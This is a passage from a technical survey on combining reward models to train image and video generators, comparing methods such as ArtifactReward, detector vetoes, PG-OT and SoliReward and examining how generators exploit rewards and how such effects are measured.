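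Hong and colleagues tested the combination more directly. They trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on T2I-R1's training set for about 3,000 steps. The reward was HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, or HPS and Grounding DINO together. They also included T2I-R1 with its four rewards.

GPT-4o then graded the images on WISE for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score.

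| Training reward | Overall, 1B | Realism, 1B | Overall, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.673 |

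At 1 billion parameters, every reward improved every grade, probably because the starting model was weak. Reward hacking is easier to see in the larger model, where HPS raised the aesthetic grade by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07, and the overall score fell. The detector also lowered realism.

Training on both rewards did better than training on either one. Realism at 7 billion parameters rose to 0.570, compared with an average of 0.496 when training on a single reward. Each reward therefore seems to have reduced the damage that the other did alone.

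A single reward can also provide this benefit. ORM alone reached a realism of 0.580, slightly above the sum's, although its overall score was lower. T2I-R1's two additional scores helped a little at 1 billion parameters and made no difference to the overall score at 7 billion. These differences in an automatic judge's grades are small and have no margins of error, so they do not establish a ranking.

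The training curves also show that each single reward mainly raised metrics of its own kind. In the smaller model, training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety. Combining HPS and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures remained oversaturated.

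The generators also made distorted objects under every reward. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Why distorted objects remained

To find the cause, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same prompt, but only one has a visible artefact. They counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher, with a tie counting as half.

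| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

HPS did no better than random guessing, which would score within 3.5 percentage points of 50 per cent about two-thirds of the time. The detector's scores differed on only 29 per cent of the pairs, 59 in all, and it was right on 46 of those.

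These counts give a rough estimate of the sum's accuracy. If the detector determines the ranking of the 59 pairs where its scores differ, and HPS ranks the other 143 with its usual accuracy of 53 per cent, the sum ranks about 61 per cent of the pairs correctly. That is better than either score alone, but the sum still ranks the flawed image higher in about two pairs out of five. HPS alone determines the ranking where the detector's scores tie, which may also explain why the pictures stayed oversaturated.

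For a prompt asking for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gives a clean image 0.3293 and a flawed one 0.3362. The detector gives both images 0.4 and ORM gives both 1.0, so every sum of the three rewards with positive weights ranks the flawed image higher. Normalising worsens the error because it enlarges the HPS difference of 0.0069 while the other two rewards remain tied.

This resembles the shared error of a same-target ensemble, which averaging does not remove, but here the members do not need to share an error. The sum is higher for the flawed image whenever one score is slightly higher and the others are unchanged.

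### A reward aimed at artefacts

Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward to score the missing property. They ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

They improved only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images, and left the model's weights unchanged. The procedure starts with a short question and collects the images that the model gets wrong. A language model uses these mistakes to write new versions of the question. The procedure keeps the versions that best fit the labels, then repeats. The final question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

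ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.80. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the images used to tune the question were separate from these pairs, so this figure may be too high. The training results don't have this problem, and the table shows them as WISE grades for the 7-billion-parameter model without and with ArtifactReward in the sum.

| Other rewards | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetic without | Aesthetic with |
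|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.600 |

Realism improved in every setting. The first row allows a comparison of two scores added to HPS. The detector raised realism by 0.10, and ArtifactReward raised it by 0.19. To reduce a given defect, including a score that detects it matters more than the number of scores. HPS with the detector still had the higher overall grade, 0.516 against 0.488, because consistency with the prompt makes up most of that grade.

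The main drawback is lower aesthetic grades, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. With HPS and the detector, the loss in aesthetics cancels more than half of the weighted gain in realism, and the overall score rises by only 0.006. On LLM4LLM, a second benchmark with automatic judges, the same addition slightly lowers the perceptual quality of the larger model's images, from 0.462 to 0.456. The benefit is therefore clear for realism as GPT-4o grades it, but less certain for quality in general.

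### A veto in place of another term

ArtifactReward is itself a learned score, so a generator could learn to exploit it too. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses artifact detectors only to cancel points that an image has earned from the preference model, so satisfying a detector never adds points.

They needed this because preference training alone failed. When they fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, or on their own preference model trained on about 5 million human votes, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined.

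The full reward has three standardised parts. The first is preference, and the second is faithfulness, the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt's content that a vision-language model answers with "yes". The third is a similar checklist for unwanted additions, which counts only if the prompt calls for a literal picture. It does not apply to a request for an Impressionist country road, for example, because that leaves room for flowers or a passer-by. The automatic decision about whether to apply the third part agreed with labels from two of the researchers on 89.5 per cent of 400 prompts.

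Separate detectors look for known exploits, such as garbled text that nobody asked for. Some compare the image with one the original generator made for the same prompt, because a drift towards photorealism is hard to judge from one picture. If $z$ is the standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

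If an image has garbled text, a preference score of 1.2 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 does not change. An image without garbled text gets no bonus. If a penalty were added to the score instead, the generator could raise its total by fooling the detector, even if the pictures got no better.

The veto does not change the other two parts of the sum, so a flawed image can still get a high total by scoring well on faithfulness. The veto also covers only exploits that someone has already noticed.

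Each of the three rewards has a weight of 1 in the sum. The final generator uses the average of the parameters from several training runs with different reward settings, since each setting had its own strengths and failures. Visitors to the Arena leaderboard then compared images without knowing which model had made them. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. The score of a second generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, with margins of error of 4 and 13 points.

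This is strong evidence that a combination of rewards can improve a good generator, as judged by people. But the leaderboard compares the whole recipe with the original models, so it does not show how much the veto, the normalisation or the better preference model contributed.

### Replacing fixed weights with achievable targets

Ba and colleagues do not use a weighted sum. Before training, their method PG-OT generates 50 images for each prompt and scores each image with several reward models. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. PG-OT keeps the images that no other image dominates, which form the Pareto front. If three images score (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5) on two rewards, the first two form the front, and the third is removed because both of the others dominate it.

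During training, the method pulls the scores of each dominated image towards the front. It uses optimal transport to match images to targets, choosing the matching with the smallest total squared distance between their scores. This removes the fixed weights, but scale is still a problem because a reward with a wider range adds more to the distance.

In a second stage, the targets are better images from the current batch. A vision-language model also checks the images periodically. If it finds signs of reward hacking, the method drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the experiments, the method dropped CLIP and HPS, which agreed with human choices in 60 and 73 per cent of pairs respectively. It kept HP and ICT, a score for how well an image matches the prompt, which agreed in 88 per cent.

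The comparison used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and included four weighted sums. The table gives the share of images that scored higher than the original generator's on both HP and ICT, higher on all four rewards, and lower on all four. Weights are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

| Training | Better on HP and ICT | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
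| Sum, 1:1:1:1 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Sum, 2:2:3:3 | 26.2% | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Sum, 4:4:1:1 | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Training on HP alone matched or beat every sum on both measures of improvement, though it made more images worse on every score. If the HP and ICT scores were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, 25 per cent of images would improve on both, so the sums did little better than chance here.

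HPS seems to have been the easy reward. With a tenth of the total weight, it improved on 80 per cent of images, while HP, with four times the weight, improved on 57 per cent. This fits the finding in *GDPO* that an easy reward can dominate despite a low weight. PickScore, which none of these runs used for training, fell slightly under all four sums and rose slightly under PG-OT.

Ten annotators also compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the 2:3:2:3 sum in 79.6 per cent of comparisons, to the original generator in 76.3 per cent and to HP alone in 61.3 per cent. The sum may therefore have been no better than the original generator, although the annotators did not compare those two directly. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/93, which suggests 93 judgements per comparison. In that case, the 95 per cent interval for the 61.3 per cent preference over HP alone runs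 from about 51 to 71 per cent.

Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to loss functions of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, which use the same upper bound $C$ for every prompt even though some prompts allow higher scores than others. In the loss as written, the shared bound cannot be the cause, because a constant does not affect the gradient. A plain sum differs from PG-OT in practice because it always rewards a higher score, whereas the first stage of PG-OT targets scores that real images have already reached.

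The ablation suggests that dropping weak rewards matters as much. With only the precomputed targets, 7.4 per cent of images improved on all four rewards. Adding the inspection step, which removes CLIP and HPS from training and leaves two rewards, raised this to 14.9 per cent, although returning the generator to an earlier version may also have contributed.

### A separate forecast for each reward

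*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards but changes how denoising steps are credited. GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. This method trains a critic, a copy of the generator's network that predicts the final reward from the noisy image, so each step can be credited for its own effect. With several rewards, the critic has a separate output head for each, which can learn that reward's scale.

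When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval with equal weights, separate heads did better than a single shared head on all three. The difference was largest on GenEval, where separate heads scored 0.499 and the shared head scored 0.424.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the comparison with GRPO is less clear.

| Method | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
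| Original generator | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 | 0.604 |
| GRPO | 0.280 | 0.339 | 0.771 | 1.393 |
| Separate critic heads | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 | 1.514 |

Liang and colleagues report the sum of the rewards as an overall result, but this sum has the same scale problem as one used for training. GenEval has by far the widest range, so its gain of 0.154 outweighs the drop of 0.026 in HPS. That drop is about 16 per cent of GRPO's gain on HPS. Using the critic thus led to a different balance between the rewards, and whether that balance is better depends on how much one values prompt accuracy.

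The paper also pairs a rule-based reward (GenEval) with a preference reward (HPS) to reduce reward hacking. A generator trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS brought back fuller scenes and more natural compositions. The paper supports this with example images and reports no human study in its main text.

Liang and colleagues observed that a KL penalty mostly slowed this kind of hacking, since runs with and without it looked similar at the same reward. Adding the second reward reduced and delayed the hacking, but the shortcuts could still become dominant with enough training. They therefore recommend stopping early even when training on both rewards.

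## Ensembles in video generation

A video can fail even when every frame is a good picture. A dancer's face may change halfway through, water may flow uphill, or nothing may move at all. Video reward models therefore score motion, consistency over time or physical plausibility, as well as beauty and how well the video matches the prompt. Each quality usually has its own model or its own output in a shared model, so developers normally combine the scores in a multi-reward sum. The main video experiments use such sums or a single reward model, and none trains a generator against a same-target ensemble.

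### What video reward models score

In 2024, Li, Feng and colleagues trained the video generator T2V-Turbo on a mixture of image–text rewards, which compare single frames with the prompt, and video–text rewards, which compare the whole clip with the prompt. Later reward models score each quality of a video separately.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoReward, which other papers call VideoAlign. It scores a clip separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. To train it, the researchers used 12 generators to make clips for 16,000 prompts. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips on each of the three criteria and could declare a tie.

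One vision-language model with 2 billion parameters produces all three scores. Its input contains a special token for each score. The tokens for visual quality and motion are between the video and the prompt, and the token for text match is after the prompt. Each token can only use what comes before it, so the visual-quality and motion scores cannot depend on the prompt. When a model takes every score from the last token, changing the prompt can change the visual-quality score of the same clip.

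To include ties, the model gives clip A a probability of winning against clip B of

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}$$

with $\theta = 5$. Clip B has the matching formula, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If the scores are equal, each clip wins with a probability of one in six and a tie has a probability of two in three. The model thus learns to give similar scores to clips that people cannot rank. (The paper prints the formula for A with the two scores in the denominator exchanged, which would cap the probability at 20 per cent.)

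Using one model for three scores saves computation, but, like several heads on one network, the three scores can all miss the same defect.

Video reward models can also become outdated quickly. VideoScore, an earlier model, picked the preferred clip in 71.7 per cent of pairs from older generators but only 50.2 per cent of pairs from modern ones, which is no better than guessing. VideoReward picked it in 72.9 per cent of the older pairs and 73.6 per cent of the modern ones.

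### The cost of a clip

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 64 H800 processors to fine-tune a text-to-video generator, compared with 32 for flow-based image generators and 8 for Stable Diffusion.

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with 13.6 billion parameters that takes 341.5 seconds on one processor to make a 93-frame clip at 480p with 50 denoising steps. Its GRPO training ran for 500 updates, each using four clips for each of 64 prompts, or 128,000 clips in total. Training used 16 denoising steps, at which a 480p clip would take about 109 seconds. Generating all the clips at 480p would therefore take roughly 3,900 processor hours, and some were larger.

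Scoring also takes a lot of compute. Two of LongCat-Video's rewards apply HPSv3, an image reward model with 7 billion parameters, to the frames of each clip. If both use all 93 frames, one clip requires 186 passes through HPSv3.

Developers can save computation by scoring fewer frames. VideoReward samples two per second, so a flicker that lasts a tenth of a second usually falls between them. Xue and colleagues sampled more frames per second when they used VideoReward, which made training more stable.

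### Still clips and other exploits

A generator can raise a frame-by-frame score by making its clips almost still. Suppose an image reward model gives frame $i$ the score $s_i$, and the clip's reward is the average over its $N$ frames. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le \max_i s_i$$

and a clip that repeats its best frame throughout reaches the maximum. Any movement that blurs or distorts a frame lowers the reward. Averaging several image reward models leaves this incentive in place, because their average is also a score for single frames.

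LongCat-Video reports that clips tended towards stillness when the model was trained on HPSv3 alone. Adding a motion reward counteracted this, while HPSv3 still improved visual quality. The paper supports these findings with example frames but does not measure how much movement each version produced.

Training a video generator with a reward model that scores motion can still reduce movement. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) compares several reward models for GRPO training of the generator Wan2.1-T2V-14B. Training with either VideoReward or UnifiedReward-Think lowered Dynamic Degree, VBench's score for the amount of movement. For a prompt about a fight in the game *Mortal Kombat*, the original clip was already largely static, and training with these rewards often reduced the motion further. Motion quality refers to how natural movement looks, and a clip with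 little movement contains little that could look unnatural.

A third reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex, adapts its criteria to the prompt and raised Dynamic Degree from 58.6 to 70.8. This comparison tested individual reward models rather than an ensemble, but it suggests that a single model can reward movement if its criteria include movement.

LongCat-Video's motion reward model favoured certain colours. The developers removed this bias by converting clips to greyscale for both training and scoring. The greyscale model also began to overfit later in training than one that used colour.

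Xue and colleagues found that training became unstable and led to reward hacking when clips for the same prompt started from different noise, so they gave those clips the same starting noise.

### Adding and removing scores

The VideoReward study includes two experiments that change which scores guide the generator. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained an internal research model with Flow-DPO, which uses pairs of clips and makes the generator favour the clip with the higher reward. The reward was either the text-match score alone or the average of all three scores. The KL penalty was either constant or faded to zero at high noise levels.

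Each win rate below is the percentage of prompts for which VideoReward scored the trained generator's clip higher than the original's, so 50 means no change. The last column is the overall VBench score, which was 83.19 before training.

| Reward and KL penalty | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match | Text match, hard prompts | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text match, constant | – | – | 65.5 | 84.5 | 83.38 |
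| All three, constant | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 73.2 | 83.41 |
| All three, fading | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 38.0 | 80.90 |

The fading penalty led to reward hacking, in which the generator improved on visual and motion quality while its clips followed the prompts less closely. Including a text score in the reward throughout did not prevent this, because the sum can rise when the other two scores gain more than the text score loses.

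The first two rows come closest to showing the effect of removing rewards from training in the video experiments. Without the visual and motion scores, the VBench result was practically the same, and text match on hard prompts was better. The percentages suggest that the hard-prompt test had about 71 prompts, so the difference is only about eight prompts. Still, the extra scores gave no measurable protection against reward hacking here. They might matter more in longer training, since Liu and colleagues report that excessive Flow-DPO training significantly reduced quality.

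The second experiment left the generator's weights unchanged and steered each clip as it was made. A smaller reward model scored the noisy clip $x_t$ at each denoising step, and the gradient of the weighted sum $r$ changed the predicted velocity $v$:

$$\tilde v = v - w\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t)$$

Here $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The table gives win rates against clips made without guidance.

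| Weights for visual : motion : text | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 26.7 |

Without the text score, text match fell far below its starting point. Guidance by the text score alone had little effect on motion. Giving motion and visual quality a weight of just 0.1 each raised the motion win rate by 17 points and lowered text match by 10. Motion therefore seems much easier to raise than text match.

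These experiments test a multi-reward sum and use VideoReward for all scoring. They show how the scores trade off against each other, but not which setting viewers would prefer. Human evaluators did compare the Flow-DPO generator with the original, and their judgements supported the gains from training with a constant penalty.

### Generators trained on several rewards

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the generator HunyuanVideo with GRPO on two of VideoReward's scores, visual and motion quality. They left out text match because its scores were unstable, and had rejected the model VideoScore for the same reason. They had also rejected another model, VisionReward-Video, because its ratings of individual qualities were inaccurate.

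Visual quality rose by 2.52 points, from 4.51 to 7.03, and motion quality by almost the same amount, 2.48 points, from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report these gains as 56 and 181 per cent, which make the improvement in motion look far greater. The percentages depend on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary in a model trained on comparisons. If VideoReward added one point to every motion score, the same gain would be 105 per cent.

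Both figures come from the scores used in training, so they do not rule out reward hacking. Human artists also preferred the trained generator in a test with 200 prompts, which is better evidence that the clips improved. A second generator, SkyReels-I2V, animates a given image. Xue and colleagues trained it on motion quality alone, arguing that the input image already determines most of the visual quality and text match. The main text includes no video run that isolates the effect of combining the two rewards.

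In image generation, training FLUX on HPS alone lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561, while adding CLIPScore as a second reward raised it to 0.687. With Stable Diffusion, GenEval was nearly the same for one reward (0.521) and two (0.522). The second reward therefore helped where the first had lowered the score, but this may not carry over to motion.

LongCat-Video used four rewards with equal weights:

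- the average HPSv3 score of all frames for the prompt "A high-quality image"
- the HPSv3 score for the clip's own caption, based on the best 30 per cent of frames
- a motion score from a model based on VideoReward, which receives greyscale clips
- a text-match score from another model based on VideoReward, which receives colour clips

The first two rewards share one reward model, and the last two come from models of the same design, so the four rewards are not four independent sources of error.

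The developers normalise each reward separately, dividing by the largest standard deviation for any prompt in the batch, whereas GRPO uses each prompt's own. If the scores for one prompt's clips have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the largest in the batch is 0.5, that prompt's advantages are a fifth of the size they would be under GRPO. This limits the influence of small score differences, which may be errors of the reward model.

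All four rewards rose during training. The developers conclude that the rewards constrain one another, which makes hacking less likely. The still clips produced under HPSv3 support this conclusion for one exploit, but the report gives no scores for training runs that each leave out one reward.

*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) trains on a fixed weighted sum of VideoReward's three scores. The survey of GRPO by Liu and colleagues describes another combination, Euphonium, which rewards both the finished clip and the noisy stages before it. Euphonium reportedly made video training converge 1.66 times as fast, but this doesn't show that it resists exploitation, because a generator can learn quickly from a reward while exploiting it.

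### SoliReward and the single-model alternative

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to make one reward model harder to exploit instead of combining several. Their method, *SoliReward*, changes the labels, the training loss and the way the model extracts a score.

Their annotators watch one clip at a time and mark it as pass or fail on a single criterion: obeying physical laws, showing people and objects without deformities, or matching the prompt. In a test with five annotators, raw agreement was 77 per cent for these labels and 55 per cent for comparisons between two clips. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35 for the comparisons and 0.49 for the pass-or-fail labels, which is still only moderate.

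Lian and colleagues collected labels for 250,000 training clips. They treated every passing clip as better than every failing one, even if the prompts differed. This did not improve accuracy over pairs from the same prompt, but it let them use prompts with only one clip. It also constrains score differences between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt leave arbitrary.

The loss for a pair with score difference $\Delta$ is

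$$-\mu\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a passing clip against a failing one, $\mu = 1$ and the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For two passing clips, $\mu = 0.5$. The loss is then smallest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Lian and colleagues call this a win-tie loss. It does not use ties between failing clips, because one may be far worse than another.

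The win-tie loss is meant to stop the reward model from giving a few acceptable clips extremely high scores because of an irrelevant feature. Suppose a group contains one failing clip with a score of −2 and three passing clips with scores of 1, 1.5 and 5. GRPO gives the top clip an advantage of 1.46, so training moves strongly towards whatever made it stand out. If the win-tie loss brings the passing scores to 2, 2.1 and 2.3, the top clip's advantage falls to 0.67 and the failing clip's drops from −1.36 to −1.73, so training concentrates on avoiding the failure.

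The protection is weaker when every clip in the group passes, because GRPO's normalisation then magnifies small differences between good clips. Dividing by the largest standard deviation in the batch, as LongCat-Video does, would reduce this problem.

### The effect on the trained generator

Lian and colleagues used the reward model for physics and deformities to fine-tune HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO. They measured the result with VideoReward's motion score and with Human Fidelity, the average of VBench-2.0's scores for anatomy, clothing and whether people keep their identity throughout the clip.

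| Training reward | Reward model accuracy | Human Fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoReward motion score | – | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward without ties | 77.63% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| SoliReward with all ties | 77.78% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| SoliReward with win-tie loss | 78.27% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The win-tie loss barely changed accuracy but clearly improved the trained generator's scores. Reward models with similar accuracy on human labels can therefore differ in ways that matter in training. Similarly, in a further experiment, adding a loss that made the reward model classify clips as pass or fail left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 78.32 per cent instead of 78.48, but lowered Human Fidelity to 0.883 and the motion score to 0.115.

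Lian and colleagues attribute that decline to a drop in the average gap between passing and failing clips, from 3.72 to 2.97. A smaller gap alone cannot explain the decline, because shrinking every score by the same factor would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. The relative spacing of the scores must also have changed.

Training directly on VideoReward's motion score raised that score less than training on SoliReward did. Direct optimisation would normally raise a score most, so the VideoReward baseline may have been poorly tuned or stopped too early.

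The other concern is that part of the gain from the win-tie loss could come from clips with less movement. A person who moves less is easier to keep recognisable, and a still clip breaks no physical law. About four fifths of the Human Fidelity gain came from identity, and anatomy hardly changed. The paper reports no measure of movement or human evaluation of the trained generator that would help check this.

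Lian and colleagues trained a separate reward model for how well a video matches its text prompt. It raised HunyuanVideo's average semantic score on VBench from 0.733 to 0.754, compared with 0.742 when using VideoReward's text score.

### Larger SoliReward models

Lian and colleagues also trained reward models of three sizes. The table gives their accuracy on clips like the training data and on clips from other generators, such as Veo 3 and Wan2.2.

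| Parameters | Physics and deformities, familiar | Physics and deformities, other generators | Text match, familiar | Text match, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 76.25% | 77.65% | 77.48% | 58.45% |
| 8 billion | 78.48% | 81.43% | 79.02% | 63.46% |
| 14 billion | 78.57% | 81.71% | 78.83% | 65.29% |

Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters helped most on clips from other generators, where it added 3.8 points for physics and deformities and 5.0 for text match. Going from 8 to 14 billion added only 0.3 and 1.8 points. Lian and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and suggest the largest model may need more data.

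The second step, from 8 to 14 billion parameters, is also much smaller than the first, at less than one doubling compared with three. Per doubling, the gain in text match on other generators rose from about 1.7 to 2.3 points, while the gain for physics and deformities fell from 1.3 to 0.3. Differences of this size are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports accuracies of 80.08 and 60.25 per cent on clips from other generators for what appears to be the same 8-billion-parameter model. Those figures differ from the ones above by more than the whole gain from 8 to 14 billion.

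Unlike RewardDance, SoliReward does not report results for generators trained with the different sizes of reward model. It also does not compare the 8-billion-parameter model with an average of eight 1-billion-parameter models. SoliReward therefore provides evidence that better labels and a different loss can improve a single reward model, but it does not show whether an ensemble would do better with the same amount of computation.

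### Disagreement and calibration in video

The main texts of the VideoReward, DanceGRPO, LongCat-Video and SoliReward papers report no test of whether disagreement between reward models tracks error, and they contain no reliability curve. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see a marked fall in quality, and they suggest uncertainty estimates as a possible remedy for future work. The GARDO paper tests the method's use of disagreement on image generators, and its extension to video remains open.

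SoliReward's figures weakly suggest overconfidence. On familiar clips, the 8-billion-parameter model for physics and deformities scored passing clips an average of 3.60 points above failing ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3.60-point lead implies a 97 per cent chance that the ranking is correct, but the model ranked only 78 per cent of pairs correctly. A minority of pairs with very large differences could also produce that average, so a reliability curve would be needed to establish whether the model is overconfident.

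VideoReward's three scores measure different qualities, so the spread among them cannot measure uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty about motion would require several models of motion quality, trained separately and compared on clips that people have judged.

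## How the effects are measured

Several of the video experiments used VideoReward both to train a generator and to judge the result. A higher score could therefore come from better clips or from the generator exploiting VideoReward's errors, so researchers also use other measures.

| Yardstick | What it can show about an ensemble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | How strongly the generator has optimised the ensemble | Whether the images got better |
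| Held-out metric | Members' errors that the metric does not share | Members' errors that it does share |
| Vision-language judge | Specific faults, such as a missing object | Faults it does not detect, and small differences |
| Human comparison | Which generator's images people prefer | Small effects, unless there are many ratings |
| Diversity measure | Whether the images have become alike | Whether they are any good |

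Training scores are not comparable between a generator trained with an ensemble and one trained with a single reward model. If one reward model gives an image 8 and four others give it 5, the image scores 8 under the first model and 5.6 under the mean of the five. Both generators therefore need to be scored on the same measure, which neither was trained on.

### When the evaluator shares the error

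HPS, PickScore, CLIPScore and the LAION Aesthetic predictor are all built on versions of CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore start from the same version. The training reward and the held-out metric can therefore both miss a defect that CLIP's features do not capture.

The KL-penalised optimum gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose all images for a prompt are equally good, so any rise in a score is false. Each of $J$ members has normally distributed errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The held-out metric has the same error variance and the same correlation with each member. Training on the mean then raises the two scores by

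$$\Delta_{\text{train}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{\beta}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single reward model produces a false gain of 2.00 in training and 1.00 on the held-out metric. An ensemble of four reduces the training figure to 1.25 but leaves the held-out figure at 1.00. The gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.25, so the ensemble's gains seem to transfer better, but the held-out metric still overstates quality by the same amount.

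Experiments give mixed evidence on whether related metrics move together. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore alone, with a KL penalty. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.279 to 0.315, LAION Aesthetic from 5.39 to 5.92 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28, while CLIPScore fell slightly. ImageReward is built on BLIP, so a shared CLIP backbone cannot explain the whole pattern. The images may really have improved, or the people who rated images for the different datasets may share some tastes.

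When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, PickScore showed no consistent upward trend. In Kim and Sim's experiment with AlignProp, PickScore fell while HPS rose. Two metrics with the same backbone can therefore disagree. Because shared errors tend to raise related metrics together, a fall on a related metric is better evidence of reward hacking than a rise is of improvement.

Counting how many metrics improve can also overstate the evidence. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) selects starting noise with a predictor of one preference score, then counts how many of four scores improve. Gains under HPSv2 and PickScore carried over to other scores more often than gains under ImageReward did. But HPSv2 and PickScore are two of the four scores and have a common origin, so improvement in both is weaker evidence than improvement in two independent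 metrics.

A metric with a different backbone from the reward model may still be a poor measure of quality. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) checks for reward hacking with four metrics that it calls independent: LAION Aesthetic, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. However, one of its training rewards, PickScore, uses CLIP, as does LAION Aesthetic. DeQA, a vision-language model that rates image quality, scored the clean image higher in 51 per cent of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, no better than chance. MANIQA, another quality metric, did so in only 40 per cent, so it tended to score the flawed image higher. *AsyncDiff* (2025) found that some existing metrics reward extra local detail but respond little to fine artefacts or faint background noise.

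### Overlap in the GARDO experiments

A metric can influence training without serving as the reward. In the GARDO paper, He and colleagues list five quality metrics as unseen: LAION Aesthetic, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3. The first two help determine which images receive GARDO's KL penalty, so the penalty tends to protect these two scores in particular. The other three are a fairer test because they don't affect which images are penalized.

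After 600 steps of training on text rendering, those three metrics were at or slightly above their starting values, so the overlap does not explain that result. By 1,400 steps, PickScore and HPSv3 had fallen slightly below theirs. The two groups of metrics differ more clearly in the run on GenEval's object detector.

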